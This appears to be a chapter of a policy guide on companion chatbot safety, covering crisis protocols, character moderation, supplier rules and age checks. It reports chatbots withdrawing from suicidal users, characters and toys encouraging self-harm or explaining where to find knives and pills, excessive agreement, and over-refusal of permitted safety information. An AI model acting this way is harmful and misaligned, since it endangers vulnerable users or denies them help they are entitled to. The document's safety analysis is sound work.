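In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used conversations with real people to study how a chatbot usually responds to someone who is vulnerable, and whether that changes over weeks. The conversations contained about 47,000 messages, counting both sides.

| Chatbot | People | Conversations | Turns | Median turns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
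| GPT-4.1 | 110 | 386 | 14,386 | 30 | Weekly chats in a four-week study |
| Character.AI | 47 | 98 | 6,304 | 32 | Donated by users |
| Replika | 45 | 47 | 26,492 | 30 | Donated by users |

The researchers sorted each user message into one of five categories. "Externally triggered distress" has an outside cause, such as a death or a bad boss. "Internal distress" covers hopelessness, anxiety, guilt and bodily discomfort. The other three categories are seeking help, expressing a significant belief about the world, and showing no vulnerability. Two-thirds of the messages fell into the last category.

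They sorted the chatbot's replies into seven categories. The examples below are invented. Each replies to "Everything feels hopeless lately", except the example of belief agreement, which replies to "People only look after themselves."

| Reply category | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary, pushback or referral | "A counsellor could help with this more than I can." |
| Relational caring | "I'm here with you." |
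| Functional support | "A short walk before bed might help." |
| Follow-up question | "When did it start to feel like this?" |
| Emotional validation | "That sounds exhausting." |
| Belief agreement | "They do. Everyone is selfish in the end." |
| Other | "Did I ever tell you about the storm off Gdańsk?" |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled the full set. On a sample, it agreed with two of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but it found only about a third of the replies that they labelled as boundaries, pushback or referrals. The true rates of those replies are therefore higher than reported.

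#### Inferring a response policy

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and works out which rewards would best explain it. Here the state s is the category of the user's latest message, and the action a is the category of the chatbot's reply.

The method first counts how often each combination of message and reply leads to each kind of next message. It then searches for a reward R(s, a) for every combination that makes the observed replies as probable as possible. The total value of a reply includes what is likely to follow:

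Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.95 × (expected value of the next state)

Finally, the method converts those values into a response policy, the probability of each kind of reply to each kind of message:

π(a | s) = e^Q(s, a) ÷ (sum of e^Q for all seven replies)

If only three replies were possible, with values of 2 for advice, 1 for a question and 0 for validation, the policy would choose advice 67% of the time, a question 24% and validation 9%.

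The "reward" summarises behaviour and doesn't show what the company trained the model to do. In most cases the policy is very close to a table of how often each reply followed each message. The more complex method helps mainly where data are scarce.

In a simpler check in the same study, using the chatbot's previous reply as well as the user's latest message improved predictions of the next reply's category by 5 to 18 percentage points. The chatbot's replies therefore depend on one another, whereas the earlier calculation assumed they were independent.

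#### Differences between chatbots and over time

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant type of response. Compared with GPT-4.1, it was 11 points more likely to offer validation alone and 17 points more likely to give a response in the "other" category, which includes small talk and missed cues. When users asked for help, all three usually gave practical support.

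Only the GPT-4.1 study followed people over time. The model asked follow-up questions less often each week, with a weekly drop of about 6.5 percentage points for externally triggered distress and 8.3 points for internal distress. The drop for internal distress adds up to about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. Boundaries, pushback and referrals after internal distress rose by 3.7 points a week. Most of this rise came from boundary-setting and referrals, and little came from challenging the user's beliefs.

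Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. They found no detectable change in the mix of vulnerable messages that could explain it, and labels from a second AI annotator also showed an increase in boundaries, pushback and referrals. But this version of GPT-4.1 had memory across sessions, so some of the decline could reflect having less to ask about a subject the user had already discussed, such as a divorce. When the researchers analysed raw reply frequencies for each person, the decline remained statistically significant for externally triggered distress but not for internal distress.

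Comparisons between the chatbots are weaker still. The GPT-4.1 users took part in an organised study with a minimal system prompt, while the Character.AI and Replika users chose which conversations to donate. The Character.AI conversations covered 112 characters, so Character.AI's lack of a dominant response may be an average of very different personalities. Replika accounted for more than half of all turns, but from only 47 conversations, a few of them extremely long. The researchers also excluded role-play unconnected to the user's real life, which is much of what companion apps are for.

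The categories can't identify a crisis either, because "I'm hungry" and "I don't see a future" both count as internal distress, though they call for very different replies. The audit also didn't measure whether people felt better or worse afterwards. Its findings suggest what an operator should monitor, especially changes in how the chatbot responds to the same kind of distress, but they don't show that asking more questions would make anyone safer.

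### A crisis protocol, step by step

Testing shows the operator where the chatbot fails. *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires anyone running a companion chatbot in the state to have a crisis protocol, which is a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. The steps below combine published protocols with clinical practice.

1. Detection. Software scans each message together with enough of the earlier conversation to understand it. It should catch "they'd manage better without me" as well as explicit statements, since feeling like a burden is a recognised warning sign.
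2. Reply. The chatbot acknowledges what the user wrote, asks directly about suicidal thoughts and any plan, and gives no information about methods. Marek should leave the story at this point and speak plainly.
3. Referral. The app offers a local helpline that the user can reach with one tap, and encourages contact with someone they trust. It could also help the user write the first message to a friend.
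4. Repeated signals. The system keeps a brief, dated note of the disclosure so that a new session, character or model can take it into account. A second disclosure that week should prompt more than the same banner.
5. Human review. Trained staff read the most serious cases, plus a random sample to check the software. The operator decides beforehand what they may do and tells users.
6. Follow-up. In the next session, the chatbot asks once how the user is and whether they reached anyone. The operator suspends sales offers and keeps the conversation out of engagement training.

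Without that last precaution, a continuation label like Chai's would count a reply as a failure if it persuaded someone to stop chatting and phone a helpline.

Fiction makes it much harder to detect suicide risk. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* policy lets characters on its role-play platform struggle with suicidal thoughts in serious stories, so the topic alone can't justify stopping a conversation. But users can also describe their own intentions through a story. Anthropic shows its crisis banner even for fiction centred on suicide, which avoids having to guess whether the user is at risk, and the small banner barely disrupts a novelist's work.

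Clinicians do more than give patients a helpline number. They may write a safety plan with the patient, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and may introduce the patient directly to the next source of care (a "warm handoff"). The Jed Foundation, which works on youth suicide prevention, asks for something similar in chatbots in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, including safety planning within the conversation and one-tap links to parents, counsellors and crisis services. It wants this to work as well in the fiftieth exchange as in the first.

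Published protocols tend to be most detailed about the early steps. CHAI's *Safety Center* describes scanning every user message, refusing or replacing unsafe replies, and notifying users about crisis services, but includes no step for repeated signals or follow-up. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for its chatbot Pi, also includes testing the company's own models and sometimes pausing the conversation. The helpline Crisis Text Line (2026) is helping Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute write common standards, with publication expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

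OpenAI has given the most detailed description of how to handle repeated warning signs. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50%. When risks were spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant.

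OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% rise could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries are a feature of ChatGPT, so an operator running an open-weight model has to build and test its own.

#### Character.AI's measures

Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would direct users to a suicide lifeline when it detected references to self-harm (*Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits*, 2024). The company later told CrisisTalk that it worked with ThroughLine, which directs people to local helplines, and with Coco, another provider of mental-health resources. CrisisTalk's tester needed several clicks to reach that help from a chat.

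In January 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *No License Required* (2026) still found weak guardrails and excessive agreement in five popular therapist characters. Oberoi's *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026) reports that Character.ai had added further safety measures by October. Oberoi could not reproduce conversations from 2025 in which, according to a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, characters encouraged self-harm and starvation.

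That is mildly encouraging, but one reporter's attempts can't rule out a failure that is rare or appears only after hundreds of messages. Liao and colleagues tested Character.AI with the PipSqueak 2 model between May and July 2026. They found crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% for the companion apps, including Replika, and 82.9% for the general assistants. Their transcripts may have missed notices that appeared outside the chat. New Character.AI chats now start on a later model, so someone needs to repeat the test.

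### False alarms and missed cases

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to OpenAI figures in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Because the share is so small, even a good detector could flag more users wrongly than correctly.

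Suppose a service has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 show such signs. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of planning | 1,350 | 150 |
| Everyone else | 9,985 | 988,515 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct. If staff spent five minutes on each, they would need about 945 hours a week, or roughly 24 full-time reviewers. A companion app may attract more people in distress. If they made up 1% of users instead of 0.15%, nearly half the flags would be correct.

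The operator should therefore require a different strength of evidence for each response. It can show a helpline link on weak evidence, because an unnecessary link does little harm. It should have stronger evidence before sending a private conversation to a stranger, and far stronger evidence before calling the police. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and that a police visit can be dangerous for some minorities.

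Too much caution can also block useful information. In a RAND study that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, Gemini wouldn't state how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

A missed case can be far worse than a false alarm. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported after Sophie Rottenberg's death at 29 that she had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT that she kept from her therapist, parents and best friend. For someone like her, the chatbot may be the only place where a warning sign appears. This is a strong reason to accept many unnecessary banners, but a weaker reason to accept many unnecessary police visits, especially if fear of them would stop people from confiding in the chatbot too.

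No detector can predict who will attempt suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A protocol therefore has to offer help that is also useful to the other 96 or 97.

### When referral feels like rejection

Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months may tell it their most distressing thoughts for the first time, and receive only a helpline number before the chat is locked. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be harmful. Chu and colleagues cite research in which replies that relied heavily on referral reduced people's motivation to seek help.

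Models seem prone to withdrawing from users at risk. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Judd and colleagues in which an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk. The usual clinical advice is to stay with the person while connecting them to help. Anthropic's protocol follows this advice by showing a banner for crisis services while the model continues to offer support. Inflection AI's option of pausing the chat is harder to defend on these grounds, though a pause could be right if the chatbot has started to make things worse.

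Keeping the conversation open is risky because it leaves the person in the long chat, where the safeguards may be weakest. For the next reply, the operator could switch to a separate model that it has tested for crises. That model would receive a short factual summary and the last few messages, but not the 300 messages of gloomy role-play before them. It could tell the user that Marek's story has stopped and that the conversation can go on.

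Even that would probably feel to some users like losing Marek when they most wanted him. An operator could find out how many by testing the handover with volunteers who have lived through a crisis and measuring how often real users keep talking or open the helpline link afterwards.

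## Moderating characters and models supplied by others

Crisis protocols deal with what the user writes, but operators also have to deal with what others supply. Other users write most characters, and outside developers provide some of the models. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and reported in June 2026 that some offered characters built around self-harm, incest, bullying and coercion. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Another was an uncle who promised to love the user in a "twisted and forbidden way".

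Enforcing a rule against such characters is harder than writing one because it takes a series of checks. These range from testing a model before users can talk to it, to hearing appeals from people whose characters the operator has removed.

### Vetting a model before users meet it

Chai ranks submitted models by user ratings, which measure what people find "more engaging or more entertaining", as Beauchamp told Latent Space. These ratings can't establish that a model is safe, and collecting them exposes users to models that may not be. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, the 5,000 or so rated replies for each model would include about five harmful ones. A platform that tried 100 models a week would show its users about 500 harmful replies a week. It therefore has to test each model for safety before users rate it.

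The operator's staff should choose the test conversations, and software can run and grade most of them. The set should include crises, sexual role-play with a character who turns out to be a child, and several very different characters, because a model that normally behaves well can behave badly when playing a character. Developers who know the test can train a model to pass it, so the operator should keep some conversations secret and change them regularly. The operator should also serve the exact model file it tested.

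None of these measures work if users connect their own models. OpenCharacter allowed this, and some users chose models without safety training. The operator could accept only models that passed its tests, but many of those users came for models that would fail them.

### Checking a character when someone creates it

Software can search a new character's description for forbidden subjects and run its picture through an image classifier. These checks should catch a character meant to act as a suicide partner if its author states that purpose in the description.

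Screening character descriptions won't catch a harmless description that produces harmful role-play. Suppose someone writes, "Retired sailor. Fiercely loyal. Hates it when people leave." Nothing in this description breaks a rule, but one model might play him as a gruff old man who sulks a little, while another might have him threaten to drown himself when the user says good night.

Researchers tested five therapist characters on Character.AI for *No License Required*, and several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals, according to Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). In the Singaporean team's tests with simulated users, the therapist character also did slightly worse than the bully, although a moderator who read only the descriptions would probably have worried more about the bully.

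The better check is to talk to the character, and Chai described a way of automating this in 2023.

#### Chai's 2023 safety framework

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) described a service on which creators gave each character a name, an image and keywords such as "bubbly". Before releasing a character, Chai fed it thousands of logged conversations, sampled its replies and ran a safety classifier over them. It discarded any character that did not look safe enough. Chai also blocked unsafe images, stored every exchange so that staff could trace replies that users flagged, and periodically reviewed conversations.

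This was a sensible design, because it tested what a character did in realistic conversations. But the paper doesn't report how many characters Chai rejected, how often the classifier was wrong, or what score counted as unsafe. Its only measure of safety is a daily word count:

s = (words on a list of unsafe words) ÷ (all words in that day's conversations)

The list covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and the researchers concluded that their model was safe to deploy.

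The word count can't support that conclusion. "Nobody would notice if you were gone" scores zero because it contains no listed word. "Are you thinking about suicide?", which a clinician would want the chatbot to ask, scores 20% because one of its five words, "suicide", is presumably on the list. The average can also hide harm that is confined to a small share of conversations. Chai had about 2 million conversations a day, averaging 500 words each, for a total of a billion words. A character that produced 100,000 words of pure abuse every day would raise the score by only 0.01 percentage points. Chai also compared scores from different dates rather than from randomly assigned groups, so a change in who was using the app could have changed the score.

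Under the framework, Chai checked characters before release. However, it frequently retrained the underlying model on recent conversations, and the paper does not mention checking the characters again afterwards. A character that had passed the check could therefore behave differently after retraining, even if nobody had edited it.

That gap has probably widened. In 2023 all of Chai's characters ran on versions of one small model, but the company now runs hundreds of models and blends them. Suppose a platform with 50,000 active characters adds 100 models a week and tests each new model with every character, using 1,000 replies per pairing. It would have to generate 5 billion replies a week, more than Chai's users would receive in three weeks if 1.4 million people a day each had one typical session.

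A fixed panel of characters would require much less testing. The operator could run each new model as the same 200 characters, including the most popular ones, those with the most complaints and some that look harmless. With 100 replies per character, testing 100 models would take only 2 million replies. The operator would find models that behave badly in general, but could easily miss a character that goes wrong on only one model.

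Chai's later Safety Center page and press releases cover messages and crises more than characters, and creators can't tell from them whether a change of model triggers a new check.

### Deciding what search and ranking promote

Besides deleting a character, an operator can keep it private to its author, let people reach it by a link, list it in search or recommend it on the front page. The checks should get stricter as a character becomes easier to find. Someone who writes a despairing character for himself knows what to expect from it, but a lonely user who sees it recommended on opening the app does not.

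Staff have enough time to test the characters they recommend. If the 1,000 most popular characters accounted for half of all conversations, two reviewers could divide them, talk to each for 20 minutes, and finish in about a month.

Ranking characters by engagement alone is a mistake, because a disturbing character may hold people's attention very well. The simplest fix is to have staff approve characters before ranking them by engagement. Blocking search terms is less effective. A block on "suicide" hides characters openly labelled with the word but misses those whose labels misspell it, and people can still reach any of these characters through links shared elsewhere.

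### Screening messages in both directions

Software needs to check both the user's message and the reply, because either can bring unacceptable content into a story. Chai shows each reply all at once, so a filter can check the whole reply before the user sees it. A service that displays replies word by word has to judge incomplete replies or withdraw text the user has already seen.

An operator that generates several candidate replies can also discard the unsafe ones before its reward model selects one. But the operator shouldn't rely too much on the filter's average accuracy. If the reward model gives shocking replies high scores because they keep people talking, it will tend to select any that the filter misses.

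Small operators can use filter rules that others have written. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set for products that teenagers use, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). The rules are written as prompts and cover romantic role-play, violent role-play and graphic content. OpenAI describes them as a starting point and not a guarantee.

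Labels on characters do much less, because they can't control how a model plays a character or what a user brings to the story. All of Seewa AI's characters are officially over 18. Campo said that his moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material, which the Bureau did not verify. AICHIKI, a role-play app from Romania, requires creators to present characters as 16 or older. Sexual role-play with a 16-year-old character would still break the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both treat anyone under 18 as a minor.

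Filters can also block harmless content. In 2021 OpenAI was the only model supplier to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose players write their own stories. OpenAI tightened its policy on sexual content involving children, and the game's developer, Latitude, supported the change. But Latitude had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked sex and fantasy violence in general, according to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. Latitude rushed out a simple filter that also blocked innocent stories, and moderators read some of what players had written.

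Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that OpenAI and Latitude agreed that August to send requests that tripped OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models. Players got fewer false blocks, but the requests OpenAI's filter had flagged now went to models that OpenAI didn't run. Any operator with more than one model can do the same, so a supplier's strict filter may simply move difficult conversations to another model.

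### Handling reports

User reports can catch what moderation software misses, but only if someone objects to it, and people who were looking for a suicide partner are unlikely to report one.

Whoever handles a report needs the earlier conversation, the version of the character in use at the time and the name of the model that generated the reply. Creators can rewrite a character's description after it passes moderation, so an edit should trigger a new check.

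Prioritising characters by total reports, rather than by reports per conversation, would send staff to the wrong ones. A character with 40 reports from 100,000 conversations has a report rate of 0.04%, and many of those reports may be trivial. A character with five reports from 50 conversations has a rate of 10%, and a moderator should review it the same day.

### Human review and private chats

Moderation eventually requires someone to read users' conversations. Rudolf Fancsiki and his wife, who run AICHIKI together, do this themselves. Fancsiki told the Bureau that reviewing flagged content means reading "all kinds of crazy stuff". Luong and Campo also read their users' chats, although Campo's site promises privacy. Seewa AI's users also upload photos, and the site has tagged about a third of the photos as "intimate".

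Operators have good reasons to read some chats. Software can't reliably tell someone writing fiction from someone in danger, and nobody can investigate a character that grooms users without reading its messages. But users confide in companions partly because they think nobody else will read their messages. Most alarms about rare dangers are false, so extra reviews mostly expose the chats of people who have done nothing wrong.

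The operator can't avoid this conflict, but it can reduce how much anyone reads:

- Software screens all messages, and staff open only the passages it flags, without the user's name.
- The system records who opened a passage and why, and a different person checks that record.
- A user who reports a reply sees exactly which messages will go to the moderators.
- Random samples are small, and the operator announces them clearly, because those users gave no reason for a review.

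Users should also know that their conversations may be reused even when no person reads them. Chai's 2023 check fed logged conversations to new characters, and few people would guess that their chats with one character could be used to test another.

A solo developer can't meet all of these conditions, since there is nobody else to check his access. He could have an outside moderation firm hold the key to the stored chats so that he couldn't browse them, but a developer whose site earns $100 a month is unlikely to pay for that. He could at least delete the sentence promising that conversations stay between the user and the companion, which costs nothing.

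### Appeals

When a platform removes a character, it should tell the creator which rule was broken, which reply broke it and which model wrote that reply. Otherwise the creator may keep rewriting a harmless description to fix a fault in the model. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal and test the character on the current model before deciding. Chai's 2023 framework describes discarding characters but doesn't describe a way for creators to contest the decision.

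Deletion also affects people who had no part in the dispute. If thousands of users talk to Marek every week, removing him during an appeal may distress many of them because of a classifier's mistake. In doubtful cases, the operator could hide him from search and close him to new users until someone reviews the case, but a character that encourages suicide should go offline at once.

### What model suppliers can do

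A supplier that sells access to its model can set conditions, monitor requests and cut off an operator that breaks the rules. The main suppliers' conditions differ widely. The table draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and *Under 18 API Guidance*, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and its guidelines for products serving minors, Microsoft's code of conduct of April 2025, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024).

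| Supplier | Romance and sex | Products for minors | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No general ban; bars sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Allowed with filters, monitoring and, where appropriate, age assurance; no sexual or violent role-play | Monitoring, audits, suspension; appeals possible |
| Anthropic | Bars erotic chats and other sexually explicit content | Allowed with extra safeguards | Monitoring, audits, throttling, suspension, termination |
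| Microsoft | Bars erotic and romantic chatbots | Bars sexual content involving children and exploiting users' age | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion |
| Google | Left to a separate policy | Bars services aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them | May review apps that lower the safety settings |

OpenAI and Anthropic have no separate rules for companion chatbots, although their general bans on manipulation and on encouraging self-harm apply. Anthropic also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, at the start of each session or in the interface. Microsoft bars customers from letting "end users" create chatbots without oversight, which would rule out a public character catalogue that nobody moderates. An earlier version of Microsoft's rules, the *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, banned chatbots "used for companionship purposes".

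Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, so an operator can face different rules for the same model depending on which company it buys from. A romantic Marek may be allowed under OpenAI's policy but forbidden under Microsoft's. Switching suppliers can therefore put a character in breach of the rules even if its description and replies stay the same. An operator should compare policies before it switches and warn creators whose characters will no longer be allowed.

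#### Checking who signs up

OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022 and has since relied on automated and manual monitoring. From November 2026 it requires approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their features. Most companion apps would probably be exempt.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested what model suppliers ask new customers. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the product, and only Anthropic asked whether it was for minors. The testers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, they had signed up as "PIRG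 AI Toy Inc.", a name that should have prompted suppliers to ask whether the product was for minors.

Asking developers about their products would give the supplier a list of companion and children's products to watch more closely. It wouldn't stop a dishonest developer, but it would make a false answer a clear reason to end the contract.

Suppliers argue that operators are better placed to protect users. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* points out that developers control a product's design, users and flow of content. This is largely right, because a supplier sees the text of a request but usually not the user's age, last week's conversation or the complaints about a character. But a one-person company may lack the staff and knowledge to protect users, and the supplier can require safeguards before selling it access. Anthropic's guidance at least directs small developers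 to a free programme from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, with templates for detecting and reporting child abuse.

Privacy rules can also limit a supplier's ability to investigate. OpenAI tells developers not to process the personal data of children under 13 unless they first arrange for OpenAI to retain none of it. This protects the children's conversations, but it means that only the operator has a record of them if something goes wrong.

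#### Two suspensions

In 2020 the game designer Jason Rohrer used OpenAI's GPT-3 to build a friendly chatbot called Samantha. His service, Project December, also let other people make characters, and one man created a close imitation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer in 2021 to restrict the project or shut it down, and asked him to add an automated monitoring tool. He refused, and OpenAI ended his access, according to Gadgets 360 (2021).

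OpenAI had reason to worry about unmonitored characters that people could make so personal. Still, users lost their characters because of a dispute they had no say in. Rohrer also alleged that OpenAI was searching prompts for the name "Samantha" and closing matching accounts. If so, a supplier can track down a single character across its customers' accounts, which an operator can't do once the character leaves its own site.

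FoloToy, a Singaporean toy maker, is an example of how hard it is to tell whether a suspension has worked. When its teddy bear, Kumma, ran on GPT-4o, it explained sexual fetishes in PIRG's tests. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained where to find knives and pills. OpenAI suspended FoloToy in November 2025, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys.

AFP reported that FoloToy's website then listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that FoloToy resumed sales after what it called a "full week" of review and testing, and that its customer portal offered GPT-5.1. The headline was probably wrong, because OpenAI later told PIRG that the suspension was still in force. FoloToy, which was still advertising GPT-5.1, may have been making a false claim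 or may have opened an account under another name. Landymore also raises the possibility that it was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

The suspension prompted FoloToy to carry out a short safety review, but it didn't keep the bear off the market, and parents had no way to find out which model their child was talking to. A public register of suspended developers would help other suppliers and shops, but developers should be able to appeal before they are listed.

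### When the supplier has no control

A supplier can't monitor or suspend people who have downloaded an open-weight model. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove that training and publish the modified model. It can sue over a breach of the licence if it finds out who is responsible, but by then many others may have copies.

Other companies still have some influence over a public service. Websites that distribute models can remove versions altered to produce abuse material, though existing copies will keep working. A firm that rents out processors can require customers to name a contact for complaints and can shut down a service that ignores them. It can act on evidence from users, journalists or the police without reading every conversation.

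App stores can go further because they review products before listing them. They could require companion apps to name the models they use, provide a working report button and pass a short test with characters that the reviewer picks from the app's public catalogue. They should repeat the test after release, since an operator can change the model on its server without submitting a new version of the app. A small website like Seewa AI can avoid these checks because it doesn't need an app store.

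Payment firms can influence websites by making moderation a condition of accepting cards. This would matter to Character.AI, where subscriptions brought in just over half of revenue in August 2026. Seewa AI, which brings in about $100 a month, has much less to lose. Payment firms see the merchant and the amount but not what Marek wrote, so they may find it easier to refuse all romantic chatbots than to identify the abusive ones. That would punish careful operators too. Payment firms would do better to require evidence of the checks described above and give operators a chance to fix problems before cutting off payments.

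Pressure on large services can move users to places with fewer checks. HereHaven's developer, Colley, told the Bureau he was trying to attract people leaving Character.AI. "You don't eliminate demand," said Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research firm Graphika, who described communities whose members teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards. Someone who runs such a chatbot on a home computer needs no host, app store or payment firm, so those companies can only make it harder to offer the chatbot to thousands of strangers.

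## Setting age checks and limits for under-18s

An operator can exclude users under 18, serve them under special settings, or apply those settings to everyone. To exclude minors or treat them differently, it has to know which users are minors. Applying the settings to everyone avoids that problem, but adults lose whatever the operator removes to protect children. A storytelling app could probably accept this, whereas an app that sells romantic role-play to adults would lose its main product. Sometimes the model supplier has already made the choice for the operator. Google's terms, for example, bar services aimed at under-18s.

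The choice also affects how hard teenagers will try to get past an age check. A 16-year-old who would lose Captain Marek altogether has a strong reason to enter a false birth date. If she could keep a version of Marek with no memory and a daily time limit, she would have less reason to lie, though some teenagers still would.

### How well age checks work

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) compares most of the methods in this table.

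| Method | Error | Privacy cost | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User states an age | Unlimited, since nobody checks | Very low | Enter a false birth date |
| Identity document | Low | The checker sees far more than an age | Borrow a document, unless the checker also wants a live photo |
| Confirmation from a bank, phone company or government | Low | That organisation may learn which services the person uses | Borrow an adult's login |
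| Face estimation | High near 18 | The checker receives an image of the face | Use an older person's face, a photo or a deepfake |
| Inference from behaviour | Unknown, probably high near 18 | Software analyses what the user does | Difficult on an established account |
| Age range sent by the device | Depends on the age entered on the device | Low | Use an adult's device |

Facial age estimation is convenient and works for people without documents, but it is least accurate for teenagers and young adults. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that even the best algorithms misjudged teenagers' ages by about three to five years on average. In February 2026, one algorithm's average error was 2.5 to 2.9 years for some groups, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication, which is still large enough that a 16-year-old can be judged to be 18.

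Operators can't tell from an average error how many minors will get through. Shufti, which sells age checks, reports that in NIST's test its algorithm passed 20.2% of underage girls as adults and flagged 15.7% of adult men as possibly underage. If those rates applied to everyone on a service with 90,000 adults and 10,000 minors, about 2,000 minors would get in as adults. About 14,100 adults, nearly two-thirds of everyone flagged, would have to prove their age some other way.

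The operator can let fewer minors through by accepting only people who look at least 25. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in this "Challenge 25" test was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. But most adults under 25 would then need another proof of age, which would affect a large share of users on a service with an audience as young as Character.AI's.

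Age checks will probably work less well at home than in the tests. NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a report on one algorithm, describes test images from visa offices, immigration interviews, border crossings and police mugshots. An official was present in most of these settings, but a teenager at home can ask an older sibling to sit in front of the camera.

Character.AI's software predicts from behaviour whether someone is under 18 and moves likely minors to a restricted version. Anyone who objects can submit a selfie, then a government ID if the selfie doesn't settle the question, PiunikaWeb reported. This spares most adults from handing over documents. However, a minor whom the software misses never reaches the selfie or ID check, so making those checks more accurate wouldn't help catch her.

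California is relying on the user's device instead. Its Digital Age Assurance Act requires an app to request the user's age range from the operating system or app store. An operator that receives this signal is legally treated as knowing the age range, even if it ignores the signal, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The signal may be of little use for small companion sites, because people can open them in a browser without downloading an app.

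### Character.AI's restriction and where users went

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). Several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. Before the ban took effect, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day. KnowTechie's *Character.ai trades chatbots for stories in under-18 safety measure* reports that the company then replaced their chats with "Stories", guided fiction in which the user makes choices. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the change would affect about 2 million people, or 10% of the service's 20 million users.

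Some minors probably stayed by pretending to be adults. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says the company's enforcement was weak and young people still got access, but its evidence is anecdotal.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that after the restriction, many teenagers asked on Reddit for alternatives, and small developers went there to recruit them. Campo kept a list of more than 40 Reddit communities where he could promote Seewa AI. Colley said HereHaven's core users were aged "16 to 25, give or take". Luong gained OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and said that people from Character.AI communities arrived "almost immediately". Many of the sites only required users to tick a box as proof of age.

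These accounts show that some users moved to less restrictive services, but not how many. They come from developers with products to promote, and OpenCharacter collected no data on age. Even if all 100,000 of its users had been teenagers from Character.AI, they would have been 5% of the 2 million affected. The rest may have found other apps, switched to general assistants, lied about their age or stopped. Nobody has published figures that distinguish these groups, so we cannot tell whether the restriction reduced harm overall.

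Losing access may also have hurt some users in the short term. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts before and after changes to companion services, using a list of 30 such events that includes this restriction. Across events, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. The rise tended to be larger when users lost more of the relationship or had less help with the transition. The combined result does not isolate the effect on Character.AI's teenagers, but it supports giving minors more than four weeks' notice, a copy of their chats and a way to find other support.

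### What California's SB 1119 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its authors call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025. The Senate passed it 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

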